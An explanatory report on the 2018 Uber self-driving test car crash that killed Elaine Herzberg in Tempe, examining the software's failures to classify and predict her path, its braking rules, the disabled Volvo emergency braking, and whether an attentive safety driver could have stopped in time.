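# The 2018 Uber self-driving test fatality and the role of the human safety driver

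## What was Uber testing in Tempe, and what was the safety driver there to do?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which the ride-hailing company Uber had added its own sensors and driving computers. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to supervise the car and take over if it went wrong. The self-driving system had been in control for about 19 minutes. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and did not brake for her. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez was unhurt, and years later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Herzberg's death was the first recorded case of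 a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

The main source for the facts is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes. It does not assign fault. Its regulations describe investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages over the accident. A "probable cause" in an NTSB report therefore explains why an accident happened and does not determine anyone's legal guilt.

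Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were parties to the investigation, and much of the evidence came from Uber's own recordings. Investigators could check some of it against data from Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had separately recorded the car's motion in the seconds around the impact. The NTSB found the two sets of data consistent. Its final report replaced a preliminary one from May 2018, whose slightly different timings still circulate.

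### Driver assistance and automated driving

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2024) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to whatever is on the road. A system still counts as an ADS if it can do all this only within set limits, such as on certain streets or in certain weather.

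Driver assistance is more limited than automated driving. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead, lane-keeping holds the car between the lines, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent. Even when a car combines several of these functions, the person behind the wheel is still driving and is responsible for spotting hazards. The usual boundary between driver assistance and automated driving comes from the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers and regulators mostly cite as J3016.

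| SAE level | Name | Who drives | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with continuous help on either steering or speed | Drive, and supervise the feature |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The person, though the feature both steers and controls speed | Watch the road and the feature constantly, and step in as needed |
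| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, under set conditions | Take over on the system's request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set limits | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. The Volvo in Tempe had both kinds of technology. Its factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) worked when a person was driving but were switched off whenever Uber's system took control.

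Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation, which the NTSB described only as the system's "intent". An SAE level describes a system's design and does not certify how well it performs. An earlier edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2018), explains that each party's role is the one the design assigns, whatever that party then does. For example, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver. The California DMV, which issues permits for road tests in the state, likewise counts a system as an automated driving system (ADS) if its makers designed it to do the whole driving task. A prototype can therefore be Level 4 long before it is sensible to leave it unsupervised in traffic.

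The test car needed a human supervisor because developers build these systems by repeated trial, partly with machine learning, and expect errors along the way. Developers of most new products expect errors too, but developers of automated cars look for some of them on streets that other people are using. The NTSB argued that a developer must therefore foresee failures and add layers of protection beyond the software. A person who can take the wheel is one such layer. California asks companies to report each year how often their test cars left autonomous mode, which the U.S. Department of Transportation describes as happening when the technology failed or when the situation required the test driver to take control for safety.

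This creates a mismatch between the car's designated automation level and the driver's job. In a 2017 presentation, SAE International drew a "bright line" between Levels 3 and 4: a Level 3 driver responds to requests from the system, while a Level 4 driver has no role in the driving. Vasquez was sitting in a car of Level 4 design, but she had to catch its mistakes whether or not it asked for help, much as a Level 2 driver does. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman describes such a driver as a supervisor and says safety depends on whether the supervisor can intervene effectively when it matters, which he calls "easier said than done".

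The comparison is inexact because a safety driver, unlike the owner of a Level 2 car, is trained and paid to watch. But Uber's system did much more of the driving than a Level 2 feature does, so its safety driver probably had less to keep her occupied.

### The Tempe operation

The car belonged to the test fleet of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), a division set up in 2015 to develop an automated vehicle. ATG had its headquarters in Pittsburgh, employed over 1,000 people, and tested its system there and in San Francisco, Toronto, Scottsdale and Tempe. The Tempe centre tested the system on the road and supplied data for improving it. It had 40 Volvos of the same model, 254 safety drivers, whom Uber called "vehicle operators", and 16 supervisors. ATG had given members of the public free rides in its test cars until November 2017, but it was not carrying passengers at the time of the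 crash.

The cars could drive themselves only on routes that ATG had mapped. To make a map, someone drove a car along the route by hand while its sensors recorded the road markings, kerbs, signals, signs and buildings. When a car drove itself, the software tracked the car's position by comparing sensor data with the map. Each car had a laser scanner (lidar) on the roof, eight radars, eleven cameras, and short-range ultrasonic sensors for parking and lane changes. On a mapped route the system changed lanes, overtook slow vehicles, made turns, and stopped at traffic lights and stop signs.

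ATG had five test routes in the Tempe area. Vasquez was finishing her second lap of the evening on an 11.2-mile loop through downtown Tempe. According to the NTSB, the fleet had travelled this route about 50,000 times. Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

ATG capped test speeds in Tempe at 45 mph and ruled out testing on highways or in heavy rain or snow. It made the operator responsible for following the weather rules. It did not restrict testing at night. The posted limit on that stretch of Mill Avenue was also 45 mph, so the car was travelling there at night at close to the highest speed ATG allowed.

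The public record gives only indirect evidence of how reliable the system was. Between September 2016 and March 2018, ATG logged 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its fleet with the cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle ran into the test car, and in two more a passer-by vandalised it. In the remaining two, the test car struck something. One car hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and the other hit a parked car after the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. These figures suggest that an operator would seldom have seen the car cause a collision. They do not show how often operators corrected the system's mistakes, which would be a better measure of how much difference the supervision made.

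### The four duties

Once an operator had switched the system on, ATG's procedures gave her four things to do:

1. watch the road and the behaviour of the system;
2. hold her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake pedal, ready to take control;
3. report unusual events, on the road or in the system, through a tablet computer;
4. take control in an emergency and avoid the collision.

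ATG told investigators that the hovering posture was there to keep operators vigilant as well as to make them quick.

The tablet sat in the middle of the dashboard, over Volvo's own screen, and showed the route and the car's progress along it. Operators could use it to log faults in the onboard equipment, mistakes the system made in situations it should have handled, and events outside the car, such as a stopped school bus. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only entries that took one or two touches, and operators were supposed to make them as soon as it was safe. The NTSB pointed out that using a screen still requires looking away from the road. Until autumn 2017, a second employee in the passenger seat had done the logging.

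Most of the time, the work consisted of the first two duties, sitting ready and watching. Researchers who study human performance describe two problems that tend to arise in this kind of work. In *automation complacency*, a person supervising an automated system monitors it less well, typically because it seldom fails. In *vigilance decrement*, a person gets worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. Both can develop during a long shift on a familiar loop.

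### How a takeover worked

To start the system, an operator on a mapped route pulled up a red knob beside the gear lever and pressed a silver button behind it. She regained control at once if she steered, braked, accelerated or pushed the knob back down. The tablet then showed two icons for ten seconds, and the operator pressed one if she could. "Critical" meant she had taken over in a potentially hazardous situation, and "Autonomy" meant she had only been responding to odd behaviour by the car.

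The system could also disengage itself, with an audible warning. If the car was about to leave the mapped area, a sound alerted the operator to take control. If she did not, a second sound played as the system disengaged, and the car began to slow gradually. A sudden fault, such as one in a sensor or in data recording, left no time for advance notice, so the sound played only as the system disengaged.

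One such handover took place on the night of the crash. According to the NTSB, the system alerted Vasquez 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the impact that it was disengaging. She responded promptly, taking manual control three seconds later. She logged the event and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. For the rest of the drive, the tablet showed nothing that required her input.

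When the system detected an emergency that required harder braking than its normal limits allowed, it did not brake for one second, partly to give the operator time to act, but it did not alert her when the delay began. ATG said it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The system sounded an alert only after that second, and only if the hardest braking ATG permitted could no longer prevent the crash. ATG expected the operator to have recognised the danger by then. It also expected her to step in only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had misidentified an object.

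The tablet showed the car's route and movement, so an operator had to judge from the road and the feel of the car whether the system was about to respond to a hazard or had missed it, which would be difficult for anyone. The alerts were most useful when the system was handing back control, but of very little use when it was still driving and had misjudged what lay ahead. On Mill Avenue, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

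## Why did the car not brake?

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, well before that last-moment alert, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead. She was walking east, about 10 feet out from the kerb of the central median, where two left-turn lanes begin to form. The car was heading north in the right-hand through lane, so she was approaching its path from the left and still had to cross the rest of the turning lanes and one through lane.

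Early suspicion fell on the sensors. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* questioned the lidar's accuracy. It also reported that Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, had speculated from a video of the crash that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided it. The video was a poor guide to what the car had detected, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, while lidar and radar emit their own laser light and radio waves and don't need street lighting. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds after radar did, and the system logged no sensor failure during the trip, but the software mishandled the detections.

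### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the system's recorded data. "Other" was the software's label for an object it could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path, and what the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
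| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; system recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
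| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The car's speed fell at the end because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, Curry Road, not for Herzberg. The software had planned that slowdown 3.6 seconds before the impact. The gradual slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before the impact was a response to her, but because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether it had begun before Vasquez turned the wheel. Vasquez pressed the brake 0.7 seconds after the impact.

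At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unidentified object partly in the car's lane, treated it as stationary, and planned to pass it on the right. But Herzberg was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

### Why the software did not predict that she would cross

To avoid a moving object, a self-driving car must predict where the object will be a few seconds later. Uber's software first labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It then generated several possible paths from the object's past positions (its tracking history) and a "goal" that depended on the label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or course.

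This method depended on stable labels, because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed. Herzberg's label changed at least half a dozen times. After each change, the software had only her current position, which was not enough to calculate her speed or direction. By the time lidar registered her as a new object, the software had lost even the speed estimate that radar made 5.6 seconds before impact. The car therefore detected something at her location continuously but did not establish that she was crossing the road.

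The label "other" made matters worse. The software had no basis for guessing where an unidentified object was headed, so it gave the object no goal and assumed it would stay where it was. It counted such an object as a possible obstacle only if the object was already directly in the car's path. This may be tolerable for a traffic cone, but it meant that the software did not count a pedestrian in the next lane as a possible obstacle until she was almost in front of the car.

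Keeping the same label for longer did not help much either, because the labels were wrong. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had classified her as a vehicle for 0.3 seconds. It combined her movement over that time with a vehicle's usual goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. At 2.5 seconds it had classified her as a bicycle and made the same prediction. A vehicle or cyclist staying in that lane would not have been a danger to the car.

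Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because it did this only for pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report prepared for the same investigation, the software could still predict such a pedestrian's path from her observed speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Consistent classification might therefore have made up for the missing goal.

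The NTSB gives two different accounts of why the system failed. In one, the system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. In the other, it could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, which is a limit on prediction, not recognition. The second account fits the rest of the NTSB's description better. The NTSB leaves the misclassification itself largely unexplained, noting only that identifying objects is a challenging task for any automated driving system.

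The software may not have needed a correct label to predict Herzberg's path, though. Going by the lane widths, the edge of the car's lane was about 23 feet from where radar first detected her, and she covered that distance in roughly four seconds, a brisk walking pace. Software that stored her successive positions and extended the line through them could have predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

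Uber's operators told investigators that they met people crossing between junctions, and their training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. Yet the software had no goal that represented such a crossing. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated in a city. It regarded software limitations as normal in a system under development, and mainly criticised Uber for having too little in place to guard against their consequences.

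### How the system handled an emergency

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had limited both how hard and how suddenly the system could brake. It capped deceleration at 7 m/s², or 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. It capped jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, at 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car would need 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the maximum deceleration allowed.

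The software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision would take more than either limit allowed. That set off the silent one-second delay, which Uber called action suppression. While the system waited for the operator to act, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. What happened next depended on whether the permitted braking could still prevent the collision:

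- If it could, the system braked, up to the limits.
- If it could not, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

These rules worked badly together. The system treated a situation as an emergency only when the permitted braking could not prevent the collision. A second later, the car would usually be much closer, and the same braking would be even less adequate. The system could therefore use its hardest braking only if the danger had eased in the meantime, perhaps because the object had moved or the software had found a way round it. If the hazard was real and stayed in the way, the likely result was an alert and a gentle slowdown, as happened on Mill Avenue.

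The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept The Self-Driving Uber Crash...*, gave Uber's simpler explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". That is close to the practical effect, but the final report shows that the system could brake fairly hard and that its rules delayed or prevented such braking in the worst cases.

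Uber's reason for the delay has some merit, because a system under development will sometimes detect hazards that do not exist, and braking hard for them can cause a crash. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these, if any, followed needless braking, so they show only that the test cars were at risk of being hit from behind.

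The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective". It objected to combining that delay with a rule against braking hard for a crash the system could no longer prevent, because together they removed protection that would have worked even when the software reacted late. The rule against braking hard is difficult to justify as a way to avoid false alarms. After a full second of checking, the software had confirmed the hazard as well as it could, and it still did not brake hard.

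### What braking could have achieved

The NTSB's table can be used to estimate roughly how much these limits mattered, though the calculations below are not the NTSB's. They start 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and, based on the recorded speeds, was roughly 22 m from the point of impact. They assume that no braking has yet been applied, that the brakes respond instantly, and that Herzberg is still in the car's path when it arrives.

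The constant deceleration needed to stop a car is its speed squared divided by twice the distance:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s², or about 0.86 g

The software limited braking to 0.71 g, but Tempe police determined that the car could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road. Braking that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact could in theory have stopped the car with about a metre to spare. Brakes take a moment to build up pressure, however, so a very slow impact is a more realistic best case.

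| Braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ (the limit at the time) | about 35 mph |
| Deceleration builds up at 20 m/s³, to a maximum of 7 m/s² (Uber's later jerk limit) | about 24 mph |
| Full 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |

The car was already slowing slightly for its turn. With the jerk-limited braking added, its speed would drop from 35 mph to about 32 mph.

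These figures suggest that removing the one-second delay, the focus of much of the discussion of the crash, would have achieved little on its own. With the original jerk limit in force, the car would still have reached Herzberg before it was braking at full permitted strength. Braking at this late stage could have made a large difference only if both the delay and the jerk limit had been removed. By the time the delay ended, the car was about 3.6 m from Herzberg, and even instant braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would have reduced its speed by only about 3 mph.

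Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies the regulation of driverless cars, reached a similar result before the final report came out. He told Jalopnik that braking at a constant 6.5 m/s² over 25 m would have cut the car's speed from 43 to 15 mph. He used the preliminary figures, which gave the car slightly more room. He also said that a slower car might have missed Herzberg altogether if she was moving quickly enough. In the 18 mph case above, the car would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later than it did, giving her time for about one more step.

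Speed differences of this size affect a pedestrian's chance of survival. Jalopnik cited estimates from an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study of American crashes that a pedestrian hit by a car has a 45% risk of death at 40 mph and a 4% risk at 15 mph. These are averages over many people and vehicles, so they don't show whether Herzberg would have lived.

Earlier braking could have been gentler. At 3.9 seconds before impact, when she had just entered the lane to the car's left, the car was 243 feet (74 m) away, and braking steadily at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. At 2.6 seconds, with about 50 m left, it needed about 4 m/s². Both rates are well within Uber's limits, so a correct prediction at either moment would have led to firm braking and no emergency. By these estimates, the failure to predict her path contributed more to the crash than the emergency rules did, but the rules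 removed most of what the car could still do once prediction had failed.

### Volvo's own emergency braking

The Volvo came with a factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking system, City Safety, which might have acted sooner than Uber's system. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. Volvo had given Uber the access needed to switch City Safety off automatically during automated driving.

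Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems called for braking. These were real engineering problems, but the companies had solved both by December 2018, nine months after the crash. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies decided when each system should take priority. Uber could probably have taken the time to do the same before the crash, or given its own software equivalent emergency braking.

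The NTSB criticized Uber for removing Volvo's protection without fully replacing it. Uber's system braked at no more than 0.71 g, and in an emergency only if that would prevent the collision. Volvo's City Safety system would also brake to soften an impact it could not prevent. In some respects, therefore, Uber's test car had weaker protection against hitting a pedestrian than the standard version of the same model, despite its added sensors.

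Volvo simulated what City Safety might have done in Tempe, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movement with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. Each version assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant pace. The simulated system detected from 50 m away that she was on a collision course. It sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, with no help from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions because braking delayed it enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

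Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is a lot to assume of a camera-based system at night. The car was also travelling at the edge of City Safety's range. The system responded to pedestrians and cyclists at speeds of up to 43 mph, and according to the final NTSB figures, the car was travelling at about 44.6 mph when the simulated warning sounded and between 43.8 and 43.2 mph when the simulated braking began. Volvo stated that the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43 mph, that would leave an impact speed of at least 13 mph, so either the simulated impact speeds of below 10 mph are too low or the system could slow the car by more than the published limits.

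Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track, using a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle and a standard Volvo of the same model and year, travelling at the same speed as the Uber car. The NTSB reports that the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is the most useful evidence about City Safety because it comes from outside Volvo and shows the system responding at the relevant speed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had also tested a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, which avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds of up to 37 mph, somewhat below the speed in Tempe.

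Track results vary considerably with the scenario, however. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, reports on its ratings page *2026 Volvo S90* that a newer Volvo avoided a child-sized dummy at 12 mph in daylight. From 25 mph, it slowed by only 12 mph before hitting the dummy. The car model, dummy and lighting all differed from those in Tempe, so the result is weak evidence about Herzberg's chances, but it is a reason not to treat Volvo's 17 out of 20 as a forecast.

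Specialists who commented in 2018 were mostly confident that automatic emergency braking would have slowed the car before impact, but less sure that it would have prevented the crash. Jake Fisher, director of car testing at Consumer Reports, told Jalopnik that such a system would not necessarily have stopped the car in time at that speed but would certainly have made the crash less severe. IIHS was more optimistic and criticised Uber for switching the system off. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said the system would have prevented or mitigated the crash and thought Herzberg might have survived, according to Claims Journal (2018).

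### Uber's technical changes and its re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with much of this design altered. Some of the changes had been planned before the crash. Together they dealt with each of the weaknesses described above:

| At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|
| A new label discarded the object's tracking history | The software kept all previous positions, whatever the label |
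| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no crossing goal | The software could give them the goal of crossing there |
| The system withheld braking for one second in an emergency | No delay |
| No hard braking merely to soften an impact | Emergency braking even if a collision was unavoidable |
| Jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | Jerk limit of 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking off | Both active during automated driving |

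Uber shortened the one-second delay and checked the effect on the car's behaviour before removing it entirely. The company told the NTSB that neither false alarms nor hard braking for imaginary hazards had increased. Fear of false alarms had been the reason for the delay, but this result does not show that Uber could have dropped it in Tempe without trouble. Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph, the software must react to objects much further away, where they are harder to identify, and unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous to the traffic behind.

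At the NTSB's request, Uber also ran the sensor data from that night through a September 2018 version of its software to estimate how the changes would have affected the crash. According to Uber, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. Uber said the software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. This is physically plausible, since a steady deceleration of about 2.3 m/s² is enough to stop from that distance.

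Uber and Volvo each tested their own product and had a stake in the results. The three-person group named on the *Vehicle Automation Report* consisted of a representative from each company and the NTSB investigator who chaired it. Including the companies is a practical way for investigators to access proprietary systems, but it makes outside checks more valuable. The Thatcham and Euro NCAP tests provided some outside checks on Volvo's claims. For Uber's re-simulation, the NTSB cites only the company's own results. Uber also tested its new software on the same crash that had exposed the old version's faults, which is easier than testing it on an encounter with a pedestrian that its engineers had never studied.

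## Could an attentive safety driver have prevented the crash?

Uber's software had failed to predict Herzberg's path and Volvo's emergency braking was switched off, so only Vasquez could have stopped the car in time. An operator watching the road probably could have done it. How much time she would have had is less certain, because it depends on the distance at which she would have noticed Herzberg, and the police and the NTSB used very different figures.

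### Where Vasquez was looking

A camera facing into the cabin recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. The NTSB analysed her glances over the almost 39 minutes that the car spent on public roads before the crash. The car was stopped in traffic for 7.5 of those minutes. While it was moving, she spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at the 45 mph limit to travel a third of a mile. That look came on her first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue.

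In about the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and ended about 1 second before impact.

Tempe police separately analyzed a shorter period of the cabin video and found that the driver's eyes were off the road for a similar share of the time. According to Good Morning America, the total was 6 minutes and 47 seconds of the last 22 minutes, or 31%. Fortune (2018) reports that police had her looking up 0.5 seconds before the impact, which differs from the NTSB's timing.

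Investigators found no sign that anything else had slowed the safety driver's reactions. A police drug recognition expert examined her at the scene and saw no grounds for a blood test, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

### Watching or listening?

Police obtained records from the companies whose streaming apps were on Vasquez's phone. The records showed that her account had streamed the talent contest *The Voice* on Hulu continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive. The police report, as quoted by Fortune, said she appeared to "react and show a smirk or laugh" at times while looking down. The police concluded that the crash would not have happened without the distraction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

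Vasquez gave NTSB investigators a different account. She said that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been interacting with the dashboard tablet moments before the crash. But Uber's records of everything the tablet displayed and everything she did on it show that she had not touched it since switching the system back on 19 minutes earlier. She could still have glanced at the route on its screen, but that would not match her account, and the video shows her looking lower down.

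Her defence lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later said in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that she was only listening to the show, over the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed. They said she was looking at her work phone. Uber required operators to follow messages from headquarters in real time on Slack, a workplace messaging app, and could discipline those who did not respond promptly.

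The argument depends on which phone she was looking at. Her work phone had a black case and her personal phone had a gold one, and Hulu was on the gold phone. According to the lawyers, the cabin video shows her taking out the black phone at the start of the shift and putting it down by her right knee, where she kept looking. They say it also shows her picking up the gold phone after the crash, apparently from the passenger seat, to make calls. The NTSB had taken the phone by the console to be her personal one.

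Anyone with the video and the two phones could check this claim. Kratter and Morrison (2022) complained to the county's chief prosecutor in a letter, *Demand For Dismissal*, that her office had never answered the claim and had merely called it an "alternative account of the events" that Vasquez could present at trial. Vasquez later pleaded guilty, so no trial jury decided the point.

The defence account has weaknesses too. Vasquez's lawyers said that her work phone was by her knee and her personal phone on the seat, but she had told investigators that the work phone was on the seat and the personal phone in her purse. She had also said that she was using the tablet, not reading Slack. The lawyers produced no record of a Slack message that she read or answered during the drive, though they believed that the software police used in 2018 to extract data from phones could not detect Slack messages.

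The streaming records establish that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it. She could have been smiling at something she heard. The video shows that she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, which her lawyers did not deny, though they said she was looking at Slack. Even a sympathetic article, Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*, accepted that she should have seen Herzberg sooner. Whether she was watching television or doing her job matters a great deal to how much she was to blame, but not to whether the crash was avoidable, because she would have missed Herzberg either way.

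### How visible Herzberg was

The video that police released three days after the crash made it look as though nobody could have seen Herzberg in time. In recordings from both the fleet-monitoring camera and the self-driving system's forward camera, she appears only in the last two seconds, her white shoes first and then the wheel rims of the bicycle. She wore a dark coat and jeans, and the bicycle had no side reflectors. Its small front light appears to have been on, but it pointed across the road rather than at the car.

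A camera with limited resolution and a modest lens records much less in the dark than a person sees. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it considerably brighter than the video suggested. Six street lights stood within about 600 feet of the crash, and five were working when police arrived. The nearest were 47 feet away on the right side of the road and 57 feet away on the left. The investigators judged that the lights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough for an operator to see her moving. They also found that nothing blocked the view of her from the driver's seat after radar first detected her.

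Four nights after the crash, police tested how far away a driver could see a pedestrian there. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothing, stood with a bicycle at several points along her likely path. Another officer drove the Uber car towards the site and reported seeing the stand-in from 637 feet away when the stand-in was just off the median kerb.

That figure is weak evidence of what Vasquez could have seen. The officer was driving at 5 mph, which left a long time to search the road, and knew to look for a pedestrian. The test also did not reproduce where the car and Herzberg had been at the same moment. On the night of the crash, the car was 637 feet away about ten seconds before impact. If Herzberg walked at a steady pace, she stepped off the kerb about seven seconds before impact, so she would still have been on the median, where Kratter and Morrison argued that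 vegetation would have hidden her. The test does show that the street was light enough for someone to see a person in dark clothes at a distance.

According to the lawyers, the detective who reconstructed the crash reduced the 637-foot figure to 143 feet to account for differences between drivers and because most drivers would not be expecting a pedestrian. The website Visual Expert calls the police tests "misguided" and the analysis "cookbook".

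Expectation matters here because people are slower to notice what they aren't looking for. A count in June 2018 recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours on this part of Mill Avenue, which had no pavements. A nearby concert had inflated that count. Kratter and Morrison put its ticket sales at 1,418, compared with 113 for the concert on the night of the crash. For an operator at ten o'clock on a Sunday evening, this probably wasn't the "high pedestrian area" that the detective had described to the grand jury.

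### How much time there was

The NTSB started its calculation for an attentive operator 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the road straightened. The car was then 243 feet away, and Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left, where a driver on a straight road would normally be looking. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the NTSB did not assume that an operator would have spotted her that early. The car was still finishing a long bend and about to come out from under a highway overpass, and drivers in a bend do not usually scan outside their own lane.

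At 44 mph (64.5 feet per second) and the 0.92 g (29.6 feet per second squared) that police measured, the same braking formula as before gives a stopping distance of:

64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

The NTSB calculated that the operator had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. It appears to have subtracted the stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the 3.9 seconds available. This limit is stricter than necessary, because 3.9 seconds is how long the car took to reach Herzberg without hard braking, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Subtracting the 70-foot stopping distance from the 243 feet available leaves 173 feet, so the operator had about 2.7 seconds to react at 44 mph.

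The 2.7 seconds and the results below are not NTSB figures. They use the same speed and deceleration and assume that the brakes reach full force immediately. Real brakes take a moment to do so, which would slightly reduce the margin.

| Delay between leaving the bend and braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | Stops about 76 feet short of Herzberg |
| 2.0 seconds | Stops about 44 feet short |
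| 2.5 seconds | Stops about 11 feet short |
| 3.0 seconds | Reaches her at about 24 mph |
| 3.5 seconds | Reaches her at about 38 mph |

Whether 2.7 seconds was enough depends on how quickly people react. According to Kratter and Morrison, the police report cited a published range of reaction times for the average person, from 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. A driver surprised at night by a dark figure with no side reflectors might well need longer. But even with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, twice the top of that range, the operator would have stopped the car in time if they had begun to respond to Herzberg as soon as the road straightened.

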